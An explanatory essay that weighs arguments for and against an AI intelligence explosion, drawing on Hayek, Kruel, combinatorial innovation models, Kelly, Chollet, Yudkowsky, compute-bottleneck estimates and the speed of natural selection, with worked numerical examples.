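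Suppose two people open cafés on the same street, one betting that commuters want fast coffee and the other that parents want somewhere to sit with a pushchair. No official could have told them beforehand which café would do better, partly because the customers had never had the choice and didn't know either. A year later one café has closed and the other has a queue, so its owner can charge more. Other people can infer from the higher price that a similar café might be profitable, and the owner of the closed café learns from its failure. In Hayek's account, people use prices to judge where it is worth searching, and they revise their plans when their expectations are disappointed, until the plans fit together reasonably well.

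A planner couldn't get the same result with a questionnaire, because much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is an ability to spot opportunities, which people often can't describe. They can use it only when the market shows them what others want and how badly.

Hayek's planner lacks facts that a cleverer planner would also lack, so his argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence is sufficient for innovation. AIER goes further than Hayek, claiming that millions of people trying things at random, with some way to find and copy the successes, "will outperform the plans of the smartest guy in the room every time". Hayek conceded that an economy could produce more if someone could gather everything that anyone knew, or could find out, and enter it into a computer. He argued that nobody had a way of doing this, which is a practical obstacle that could shrink as machines get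 better at collecting and using information.

Hayek also distinguished what markets find from what science finds. Markets reveal particular and often temporary facts, such as whether a street needs another café. Scientists look for lasting regularities that hold everywhere. AI research needs both kinds of fact, but whether a training method works doesn't depend much on local circumstances. Hayek counted science as a discovery procedure too, and he thought nobody could test either procedure directly. To measure how many of the relevant facts competition uncovers, an economist would already have to know them all. The only available test is to compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought history clearly showed that the competitive ones did better. However, the competitors in that test are people who plan with some care, so it can't show how well markets would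 do without intelligence.

### Unknown unknowns

The blogger Alexander Kruel used the comparison with evolution to argue against the intelligence explosion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post from about 2011. He used Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for discoveries that nobody yet knows are there to make. He described intelligence as only a searchlight for finding them, and thought that both intelligence and evolution "rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty".

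Kruel granted that intelligence has several advantages over evolution. It can pursue goals, think ahead, run experiments, copy solutions from others, and jump to a better design even when all the designs in between are worse. But he thought these advantages helped mainly within known territory, and that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require something from outside it. Even Einstein, he wrote, was lucky to work at a time when earlier discoveries had made his own possible. He also argued that engineers, despite being able to study dragonflies and eagles, had built nothing as agile or energy-efficient. Aircraft do outperform these animals on other measures, such as how much they can carry across an ocean.

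Kruel argued that an explosion requires each increase in intelligence to extend the searchlight's reach by more than the distance to the next discovery grows. This is close to the growth equation's condition that λ must be larger than β. Kruel didn't think this was a reasonable assumption, but he gave no numbers, and later estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

Smarter searchers could gain a lot even if discovery depends on luck. Suppose one experiment in every 1,000 leads to a discovery by chance. A laboratory that runs 10 experiments a week will wait about two years for a discovery on average. One that runs 100 a week will wait ten weeks, or five if its staff can also tell in advance that half of the experiments are hopeless. Kruel's conclusion requires that smarter searchers couldn't run many more experiments or rule out many hopeless ones, and he didn't argue for that.

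Kruel's argument about feedback is stronger. A mind running on a computer might think very fast, but to learn how to charm people it would have to talk to them and wait for their reactions. This argument about generation time applies only when attempts are slow to evaluate, as one of his own examples shows. He asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A commenter later pointed out that a program had now done so by playing against itself, without having to wait for anyone.

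### When tinkering explodes

Kruel and TJ both saw the importance of trial and error as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence would explode. In an equation proposed by the economist Roger Koppl, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and their co-authors, invention by trial and error itself grows explosively.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, begin with the biologist François Jacob, who compared natural selection to a tinkerer making do with string, bits of wood and old cardboard. They think human technology grows in the same way. People modify something that already exists, or combine several existing things, and keep the result if it is an improvement. The aeroplane, for example, combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025)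 adds the first passenger trains, in which a steam locomotive of the kind used in coal mines pulled carriages built for horses. Each success then becomes a possible part of later inventions. The equation is

M_{t+1} − M_t = P × Σ α_i C(M_t, i), summed from i = 1 to i = M_t

Here M_t is the number of types of goods at time t, and C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. Pα_i is the chance that each such combination gives a new good worth having. The values of α_i fall as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make use of. In practice, the model includes only combinations of up to four goods.

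In the simplest interesting case, things combine only in pairs. Suppose 1 in 100 pairs yields something new in each round, so Pα_2 is 0.01 and every other term is zero. Ten things make 45 pairs, which add 0.45 new things in a round, an increase of 4.5%. A hundred things make 4,950 pairs, which add 49.5 new things, an increase of 49.5%. The table shows the process starting from ten things, counting fractions of a thing.

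| Round | Number of things | Growth in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 21 | 10% |
| 21 | 92 | 46% |
| 24 | 472 | 236% |
| 27 | about 1 million | about 500,000% |

The first doubling takes about 12 rounds. Fifteen rounds later there are a million things. This roughly follows the growth equation with r = 2, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which new things appear at random moments instead of in rounds. They proved that if nothing drops out of use, the number of things is certain to reach infinity in a finite time, even when only pairs can combine. For the example above, their formula gives an average wait of about 22 rounds. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, point out that a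 process with discrete rounds never reaches infinity. Ord doubts a vertical asymptote in AI progress for the same reason.

Things drop out of use, as carriages did after the car. If 5% of things disappear in each round of the pairs-only example, a stock of 10 shrinks, a stock of 11 stays the same size, and a stock of 12 grows. Steel and colleagues proved that, with a constant rate of loss, the process eventually either explodes or dies out. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also derives a singularity from the continuous equation, but notes that in some cases it doesn't occur if goods become less useful with age.

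*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) uses the model to explain the Industrial Revolution. It compares the model with 2,000 years of world GDP and with American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, and concludes that the explosion about 250 years ago was inevitable. The earlier paper calls this explanation "deflationary" because it needs no special cause such as English institutions or Protestant ethics, only people tinkering in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years until they had enough parts.

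In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) calls this curve-fitting. The model uses a P of about 0.0006 because that value fits the GDP figures, and he finds no independent evidence for it. The limit of four components also rules out an ordinary pencil, which has at least five. He thinks the most serious mistake is to keep P and the α_i fixed. The chance that a combination succeeds surely depends on the intelligence and persistence of the people who try it, and on whether their government lets them. In the pairs-only example, inventors who were twice as good at making pairs work would cut the average wait from 22 rounds to 11.

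Diamond is right about the fit, because many processes produce a long flat line followed by a steep rise, so matching that shape is weak evidence for any one of them. A fixed P also leaves out the fishing-out effect. If the success rate in the example halves every time the number of things doubles, the explosion disappears and the number of things grows at a steady rate of about 5% per round.

But the model reveals a gap in the objection even if it is not a correct history of the Industrial Revolution. The tinkerers in it have some intelligence, which is part of what P measures, but they are no cleverer at the end than at the start. Progress explodes anyway, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of things. Someone could therefore accept everything TJ wrote about the iPhone and Faraday, deny that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, and still expect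 explosive progress. TJ did expect technological change to keep accelerating. To rule out every kind of explosive progress, an objector needs a further argument that something else will hold it back.

One candidate is the capacity to test combinations, which the model treats as unlimited. A million things make about 500 billion pairs, and somebody has to try them. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations can be tested, but leave it for future work. If the inventors in the pairs-only example could never try more than 45 pairs a round, they would keep adding 0.45 things a round and would need 200 rounds to get from 10 things to 100. To go faster, they would have to choose better pairs or try more of them. A machine that tested pairs a thousand times as fast would speed them up a great deal, even if it was no better than they were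 at guessing which pairs would work.

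## The view that intelligence is one input among several

Many people who doubt that progress will explode accept that intelligence drives innovation, but think that innovation also needs experiments, materials, computing power, institutions and time. A shortage of any one of these can limit what the others contribute. On this view, the effect of much better thinking depends on how far it can replace the other inputs.

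### Thinking and trials

Kelly argued in The Technium in 2008 that people who expect a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work, a mistake he called "thinkism". He argued that no mind could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data aren't in it. Somebody has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can be fast, but people have to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

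Kelly returned to the subject in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017, and concluded that intelligence is "only one factor in progress". In both essays he had no doubt that a superhuman AI could speed up science, so he disagrees with believers in an explosion about how large the speed-up would be.

Suppose an innovation takes ten months, of which three go on thinking and seven on trials. The team runs 14 trials, one after another, and each takes half a month. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take seven months, so even an infinitely fast mind would speed it up only 1.43 times. But if better thinking also let the team skip half of the trials, the project would take three and a half months, and the gain would be 2.86 times. In general,

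speed-up = 1 / (a/k + (1 − a)/n)

Here a is the share of the time that thinking takes, k is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and n is how many times shorter the total time spent on trials becomes. If a is 0.3 and n stays at 1, the speed-up cannot exceed 1.43, however large k becomes.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, is mostly about n. It lists four ways to shorten the experimental part of research: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones to begin with. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. In a project that began with a thousand trials, n would then be 100 and the speed-up would be 143 times.

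The ten-month project couldn't gain that much, because the team has to run at least one trial, which takes half a month. The largest possible speed-up is 20 times. Running all 14 trials at once has the same limit. It also needs 14 sets of equipment and works only if no trial's design depends on another's result. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest where a single trial is slow, as in a study of whether a drug lengthens human life.

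*Think Twice* also gives historical examples of missing ideas. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. This is good evidence that people can have all the materials for an invention for many centuries without thinking of it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because anyone can pick such cases with hindsight. The other main example, the burst of invention during the Second World War, is harder to use as evidence because governments also spent far more money and employed far more scientists.

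### Civilisation as the inventor

People who disagree about these limits often disagree about how technology grows. One view is that the abilities of individual minds are the main constraint, so growth could take off within months once machines surpass people at most mental tasks. The other is that growth depends on a society's power to achieve its goals, which lies mostly in its tools, energy supply and organisation. On this view, technology has been improving itself for centuries, because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Machines that outthink people would therefore relax one constraint among many.

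Some facts fit better with the view that many things constrain innovation. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, but technology has changed beyond recognition. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth in the world economy slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

These facts suggest that innovation can increase without greater intelligence, but greater intelligence might still have increased it more. The growth figures are similarly inconclusive, because population growth also slowed after the 1960s and a machine that excels at arithmetic still leaves most of the work of invention to people.

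François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, drew a stronger conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, a culture, books and computers. A clever child raised in the jungle would invent very little, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, and the brains of researchers "were never a significant bottleneck". If one part of the system improved itself, other parts would hold it back. He wrote that physicists achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

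Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but noted that "some" could mean three days or three decades. He thought that differences among people are little evidence of what a machine could do, since all human brains have nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that no human can. He argued that intelligent people look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some medieval input such as wheat.

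Yudkowsky also guessed, without giving data, how much faster AI research could go. If researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers to experiment on, he thought progress might be 50 times faster. With ordinary researchers and processors a thousand times as fast, he expected a gain of at most five times. In the formula above, a gain of 50 times from faster thinking alone would require thinking to take up 98% of the time. Yudkowsky instead expected the researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner. His guesses therefore depend on an assumption, opposite to Chollet's, that thought can replace a great deal of computing power.

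### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which describes how easily producers can use more of one input to make up for less of another. A removal firm can hire fewer porters if it buys a lift for its van, so porters and lifts are *substitutes*. It can't replace drivers with more vans, so drivers and vans are *complements*. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, output approaches a ceiling as one input increases and the other stays fixed.

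A standard formula gives the output from an amount T of thinking and an amount E of experiments. With the weights from the ten-month project, it is

output = [0.3 × T^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.7 × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(0.3/T + 0.7/E), the same arithmetic as before. The table shows the factor by which output rises when thinking increases and experiments stay fixed. The values for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are limits of the formula.

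| σ | Ten times as much thinking | A thousand times as much | Unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.7 | 104 | no ceiling |

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Kording, a neuroscientist who works on AI, and Marinescu, a labour economist, apply this formula to the whole economy. They divide production into intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, and physical tasks, which need a body or a machine in a particular place. They treat the two as complements, so the benefits of extra intelligence level off, which they call *intelligence saturation*. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares this to baseball, where some balls are too far away or too fast for a player's muscles, however well the player's brain predicts their path.

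Their argument also depends on how slowly physical inputs grow. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the amount of capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

The evidence that intelligence saturates is weaker. Kording and Marinescu take their value of σ from research on capital and labour in manufacturing, not from measurements of intelligence and physical inputs. They note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and that American workers surveyed in 2024 reported that generative AI saved them an average of 1.4% of their time. These small gains fit saturation, but they would also appear if firms were slow to adopt a new tool, or if the chatbots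 of 2024 weren't yet very capable.

A reader of Kording's post also objected that if robots are limited mainly by poor control software, better AI would expand the physical side of the economy too. The ceiling in the model exists only while physical inputs stay fixed or grow slowly.

The economist Noah Smith discussed a different kind of saturation in Noahpinion in 2026. He quoted Chollet, who by then thought of intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill. Efficiency has a maximum, so improving it is like "making the ball rounder", and a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. There may not be much more intelligence to have, whereas in Kording and Marinescu's model machines can keep getting more intelligent, with less and less benefit. Smith thought Chollet could be right, because even a perfect reasoner can't extract more information than the data contain,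 and in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error soon ruins a forecast.

Smith nevertheless expected that AI could bring huge gains in productivity, for three reasons that don't require it to be much smarter than people.

- Companies can build more of it. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, but anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AI systems in parallel.
- It could collect practical know-how that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose extraordinarily smooth mirrors depend on small tricks spread among many employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might learn such tricks and test improvements quickly.
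- It might find patterns too complicated for a person to understand or explain. Language models produce fluent language, although linguists never found simple laws that would let them do the same.

Smith describes intelligence as "one production factor among many", but a factor that owners can multiply at will is very unusual. His argument about data centres also resembles Ord's idea of a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows without any of them becoming smarter. A limit on individual intelligence therefore wouldn't rule out an explosion in the amount of research.

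Several people who expect AI to change the economy gradually make an exception for AI research. Kording and Marinescu point out that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, and suggest that intelligence may have better returns when people use it to improve intelligence. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference lecture, defends a gradual view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break. The relevant value of σ for forecasting takeoff is therefore the one for AI research, and a value for the whole economy is little help.

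### Researchers and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more research labour could make up for a fixed supply of it. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

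Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared relative prices with computing power per employee and found a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. On this estimate the two are strong substitutes, so a large enough increase in AI labour could keep speeding up research on the same chips.

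They then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as the price of computation fell. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

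The data can't settle which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first estimate, but its result changed when they accounted for the size of the largest models, which they point out shouldn't happen if its assumption were correct. For the second estimate, they knew only that OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

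The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. With a standard error of about 0.1, it is also too close to 1 to show which side the true value is on.

The threshold determines which condition an explosion has to meet. As before, λ is the return to more research effort and β measures the fishing-out effect. The supply of chips stays fixed.

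| σ | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| exactly 1 | λ multiplied by the weight of labour is larger than β |
| below 1 | β is negative, so each discovery makes the next one easier |

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the one the growth equation gives. The usual estimates of the returns to software research therefore settle whether an explosion is possible only if computing power isn't a bottleneck. If σ is below 1, an explosion is much less plausible, because the condition for one would also let human researchers cause it without AI.

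In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on computing power mixed. For them, the main uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve the methods for doing so.

A single improvement of that kind would not be enough, though. If researchers learned to draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. That would greatly raise the ceiling but not remove it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, removing it requires AI systems to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The same problem arose in the ten-month project, where faster thinking soon stopped helping unless it also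 reduced the number or length of the trials.

### Partly automated invention

Besides a shortage of experiments, another possible bottleneck is work that machines can't do. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model of what happens when machines gradually take over the tasks involved in invention. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains their result with a simplified example.

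Technology can be pictured as a staircase on which each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, they climb one step per century. If robots do everything instead, and each step makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many of them, each new step has ten times the workers for twice the work, so it takes a fifth of the time. After a step that took 100 years, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year.

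In the third case, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks every year, so after a century people do only a tenth of the tasks they did at the start. Growth still doesn't approach the all-robot case, because Clancy assumes that every task is essential. An invention isn't finished until people have done their part, however quickly the robots do theirs.

The number of people available for each remaining task grows by about 3% a year, of which 0.7% comes from population growth and 2.3% from people whose old tasks machines have taken over. It therefore doubles in about 23 years, which is just enough for the next step, so civilisation climbs one step every 23 years whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. This is over four times as fast as people working alone, but the pace stays constant until machines can do every task, when growth begins to accelerate.

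This would explain how computers could take over more and more research work for decades without growth speeding up. It also seems to contradict Tadepalli's model, in which an explosion can happen even though people always keep some tasks. The difference comes from two assumptions.

In Clancy's model, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share of tasks left to humans halves about every 30 years. In Tadepalli's model, that share halves whenever AI technology improves by a certain factor. Faster AI progress therefore brings the next halving sooner, which can speed up research further.

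Tadepalli also lets tasks partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI labour were unlimited, halving the share of tasks left to humans would then raise the most that researchers could achieve almost sixfold, compared with twofold if no task could replace another. Clancy similarly argues that if robots could analyse data but not run experiments, and more analysis could make up for fewer experiments, the outcome would be much like full automation.

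To rule out acceleration, an objector who finds a task that machines can't do also has to show either that other work can't replace that task or that automation of the remaining tasks won't speed up enough.

### Why "main driver" is the wrong quantity

TJ's objection depends on whether intelligence is the largest input to innovation. But the growth equation allows an explosion even if research labour plays a small role, and a slowdown even if it plays a large one.

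When AI systems have taken over the research in a field and computing power isn't a bottleneck, the exponent in the growth equation is r = 1 + λ − β.

| | λ | Gain in pace from doubling the researchers | β | r | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field A | 0.3 | 1.23 times | 0.2 | 1.1 | progress accelerates |
| Field B | 0.9 | 1.87 times | 1.2 | 0.7 | progress slows |

Doubling the number of researchers barely changes the pace of progress in Field A but almost doubles it in Field B. By that measure, labour is a minor input in A and a major one in B. But discoveries in A get harder to find so slowly that even a weak response to extra labour keeps progress accelerating. In B, each doubling of the technology cuts the percentage growth rate by more than half if labour stays the same, and the larger workforce can't fully make up for it.

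Measuring exactly what share intelligence contributes wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose that thinking has a weight of 0.3 in the earlier formula, λ is 1 and β is 0.2. At the start, 1% more thinking raises research output by 0.3%, whatever the value of σ. If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can raise output only 1.43 times, and progress eventually slows. If σ is 1, the return to thinking stays at 0.3, which is larger than β, so progress accelerates. If σ is 2, the return rises towards 1 as thinking becomes abundant, and progress accelerates much more. Someone studying the history of such a field could find that thinking had contributed 30% in all three cases and still not know which future to expect.

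## How natural selection and markets compare with deliberate design

Natural selection and markets both produce good designs, and the objection relies on both. But the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about speed, so it matters how fast each process works and how much human thinking contributes. Kruel asked what evidence there was that intelligent experiment has an enormous advantage over evolutionary discovery, relative to the resources it uses. Population genetics provides part of the answer, because biologists can use it to calculate how fast natural selection works.

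### The speed of natural selection

Suppose a mutation appears in one animal and its carriers have, on average, 3% more offspring than other animals. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives two standard formulas for what happens next:

chance that the mutation spreads to the whole population ≈ 2s

generations it takes to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

Here s is the mutation's advantage (0.03 in this case) and N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading, and if it does, spreading takes about 768 generations.

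The chance is low because a mutation with a single carrier can easily be lost through bad luck. If carriers pass on an average of 1.03 copies of the mutation and the number varies at random, about 36% of such mutations disappear in the first generation because their carrier passes on none. Most of the others disappear within a few dozen generations.

For a beneficial mutation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to 100,000 and grows by 3% per generation. The mutation is almost universal when the ratio reaches 100,000 to 1. This ten-billion-fold rise takes 768 generations, or about 19,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation. A mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million would need 2,763 generations, or nearly 70,000 years.

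The right mutation also has to appear before it can spread. If copying errors change a given letter of DNA once in 100 million copies, a particular change would appear about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. With a 6% chance of success each time, the mutation would have to appear about 17 times on average, which would take about 1,700 generations. That is longer than the roughly 920 generations it would then take to spread.

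Designs with interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that carry mutation A. While only 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B can spread only once A is common, and a third mutation that depends on both can spread only once B is common too.

Yudkowsky contrasts natural selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. She can design a part to work with another that doesn't exist yet, change several parts at once, and learn from a single failed test. She can then post her code on the internet for others to use, whereas a new venom that evolves in snakes can't spread to foxes.

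The comparison is a little unfair, because the programmer starts with a language, a computer and a brain that took a very long time to develop. The figure of 768 generations is also for a single mutation, and natural selection can act on many at once, though biologists disagree about how many.

### How much selection can achieve in a generation

One way to measure the total is in *bits*, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, that is one in eight, or three bits of selection.

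R. P. Worden argued in a 1995 paper that this kind of reasoning puts a speed limit on evolution, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, another of Yudkowsky's 2007 posts, put the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation for the whole gene pool. At that rate, a species would need a million generations to gain as much information as a small digital photograph contains.

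Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much useful information selection could protect from copying errors. He assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation, and concluded that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes. His own computer simulation contradicted this, and he added a notice to the post saying that the calculation had failed. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the mistake was probably the assumption that each death removes only one harmful mutation. The animals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove many. If the average animal carries 10,000 harmful mutations, the less fit half of the population might carry about 100 more each than the fitter half.

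The physicist David MacKay had already challenged Worden's limit in 1999. He calculated that a population without sex could gain about one bit per generation, while a sexual population could gain roughly the square root of the size of its genome. For a genome with a billion sites, that is about 30,000 bits. Sex helps because it brings good mutations from different ancestors together in one animal. Worden replied that MacKay's result didn't apply to any living thing because it relied on the unrealistic assumption that each gene adds its own fixed amount to fitness.

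*The "New Synthesis"*, an article on evolutionary genetics, helps to explain why these calculations differ so much. Selection is more efficient if every animal below some level of fitness fails to breed, the rule Yudkowsky used in his simulation. It is less efficient if each gene's effect depends in arbitrary ways on other genes, as Worden thinks it often does.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by comparing how a population evolves with selection and how it would evolve without it. For example, if selection fixes ten letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, the population has gained 20 bits, because each letter is one of four. Their limit is

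information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and it can't be very large because no animal can have unlimited offspring. If C were 0.001 bits, a population of 100,000 with k = 2 could gain at most 200 bits per generation.

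This limit rises with population size, so one bit per generation is not a universal maximum. Real populations may still fall far below the limit. Hledík and colleagues also found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on many genes, which means each of those genes changes slowly. Natural selection may therefore improve thousands of genes in parallel and still need thousands of generations to produce a design whose parts have to evolve in a particular order.

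### Bacteria and citrate

In the late 1980s, the biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known laboratory test of natural selection by growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a sample of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose.

The liquid also contains about twelve times as much citrate, a food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe for a different kind of experiment, in which citrate helped penicillin kill unwanted bacteria. Laboratories kept copying the recipe after they no longer needed the citrate.

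After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Their descendants improved this ability and dominated the population by about generation 33,000. The other eleven populations had not evolved it by 2018, after more than 60,000 generations.

The first step was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA. The cell already had a gene for taking in citrate, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The error put a second copy of the gene next to an active DNA switch. The cells could then take in a little citrate, and later mutations let them take in all of it.

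To find out why this took so long, Leon and colleagues inserted an equivalent change into the original strain and into 23 strains from later points in the experiment. In the original strain, the change gave an advantage of about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference they could measure, so it was probably slightly useful from the start. But cells with the change were competing with cells whose mutations improved their growth on glucose, which gave a larger advantage.

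As the bacteria adapted to glucose, many of them became worse suited to citrate. The change was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20%. It became useful again only in a lineage that arose later, where it gave an advantage of about 2%. By then, the population was adapting more slowly, so the early citrate users could survive until further mutations improved their ability to use citrate. Selection had favoured the best immediate improvements, and these blocked a much larger one for thousands of generations.

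A microbiologist who read the list of ingredients could have noticed the unused citrate within a minute. Working out how to make the bacteria eat it would have been much harder, and Leon and colleagues knew which change to insert only because the bacteria had already evolved it. But once people knew the change, they could put it into two dozen strains without waiting for it to evolve in any of them.

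### What selection does better

Natural selection can run an enormous number of trials at once. In a population of a million, the mutation in the earlier example would appear about once every hundred generations. In a population of ten billion with the same error rate, it would appear a hundred times in every generation, and about six of those copies would probably survive. But the mutation would still take about 1,500 generations to spread, because even a very large population has to replace its members by reproduction.

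Short generations also speed up selection. At the pace of Lenski's experiment, 768 generations take between four and five months. This is one reason it would be wrong to conclude from human evolution that selection is always slow.

Selection also works without a theory of what is being improved. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* says that a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected Lenski's bacteria to reach maximum fitness after a few thousand generations. They were still adapting after 61,500. One success can create openings for others. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) studied how cells in the citrate-using population evolved to feed on substances that other cells released.

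Readers of Yudkowsky's post defended trial and error on similar grounds. One pointed out that random changes are worth trying if each test takes few enough resources. Another said that when engineers struggle to improve a complicated system by even 1%, blind trials may find gains that they would never reach by analysis. A third thought that reasoning beats evolution where people have enough knowledge, but that trial and error may be better where knowledge is scarce and hard to get.

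These are good reasons for a designer to use selection. Plant breeders have done so for thousands of years, choosing which plants to cross, which traits to keep and when to stop. An intelligent designer can therefore get most of the benefits of selection where trials are easy to run, and rely more on planning where trials are difficult or going badly, which natural selection can't do.

### Flight and altruism

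Kruel gave two examples of natural selection matching or outdoing human designers. In the first, he compared aircraft with flying animals, citing how much each can lift. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. The cargo version of the Boeing 747 does slightly better, taking off at almost twice its empty weight. But the eagle can also snatch its load from a mountainside or out of the sea, so Kruel concluded that engineers had never built anything that far surpassed natural flight.

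His readers replied that he had ignored size. If an animal becomes ten times as long and keeps its shape, its weight rises a thousandfold but the cross-section of its muscles rises only a hundredfold, so it is only a tenth as strong relative to its weight. An ant can lift many times its own weight because it is small, and one reader pointed out that a giant ant couldn't breathe. An aircraft that is tens of thousands of times the size of an eagle and still has a higher ratio of load to weight is therefore much better at carrying things than the ratio suggests.

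Another reader objected to the choice of example because cars, trains and ships carry people faster and for longer than any animal can. The time taken also matters, since insects have been flying for over 300 million years, while the 747 first flew little more than 65 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

Kruel was right that engineers didn't go straight from no flight to flight better than a bird's in every way. But aircraft changed the world without becoming as agile as a dragonfly. Similarly, an AI might start an intelligence explosion by surpassing people only at AI research.

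Kruel's other example was altruism. He thought evolution had shown an ingenuity people hadn't matched, because it had produced behaviour that works at a level above the individual. He therefore concluded that intelligence "isn't many levels above evolution".

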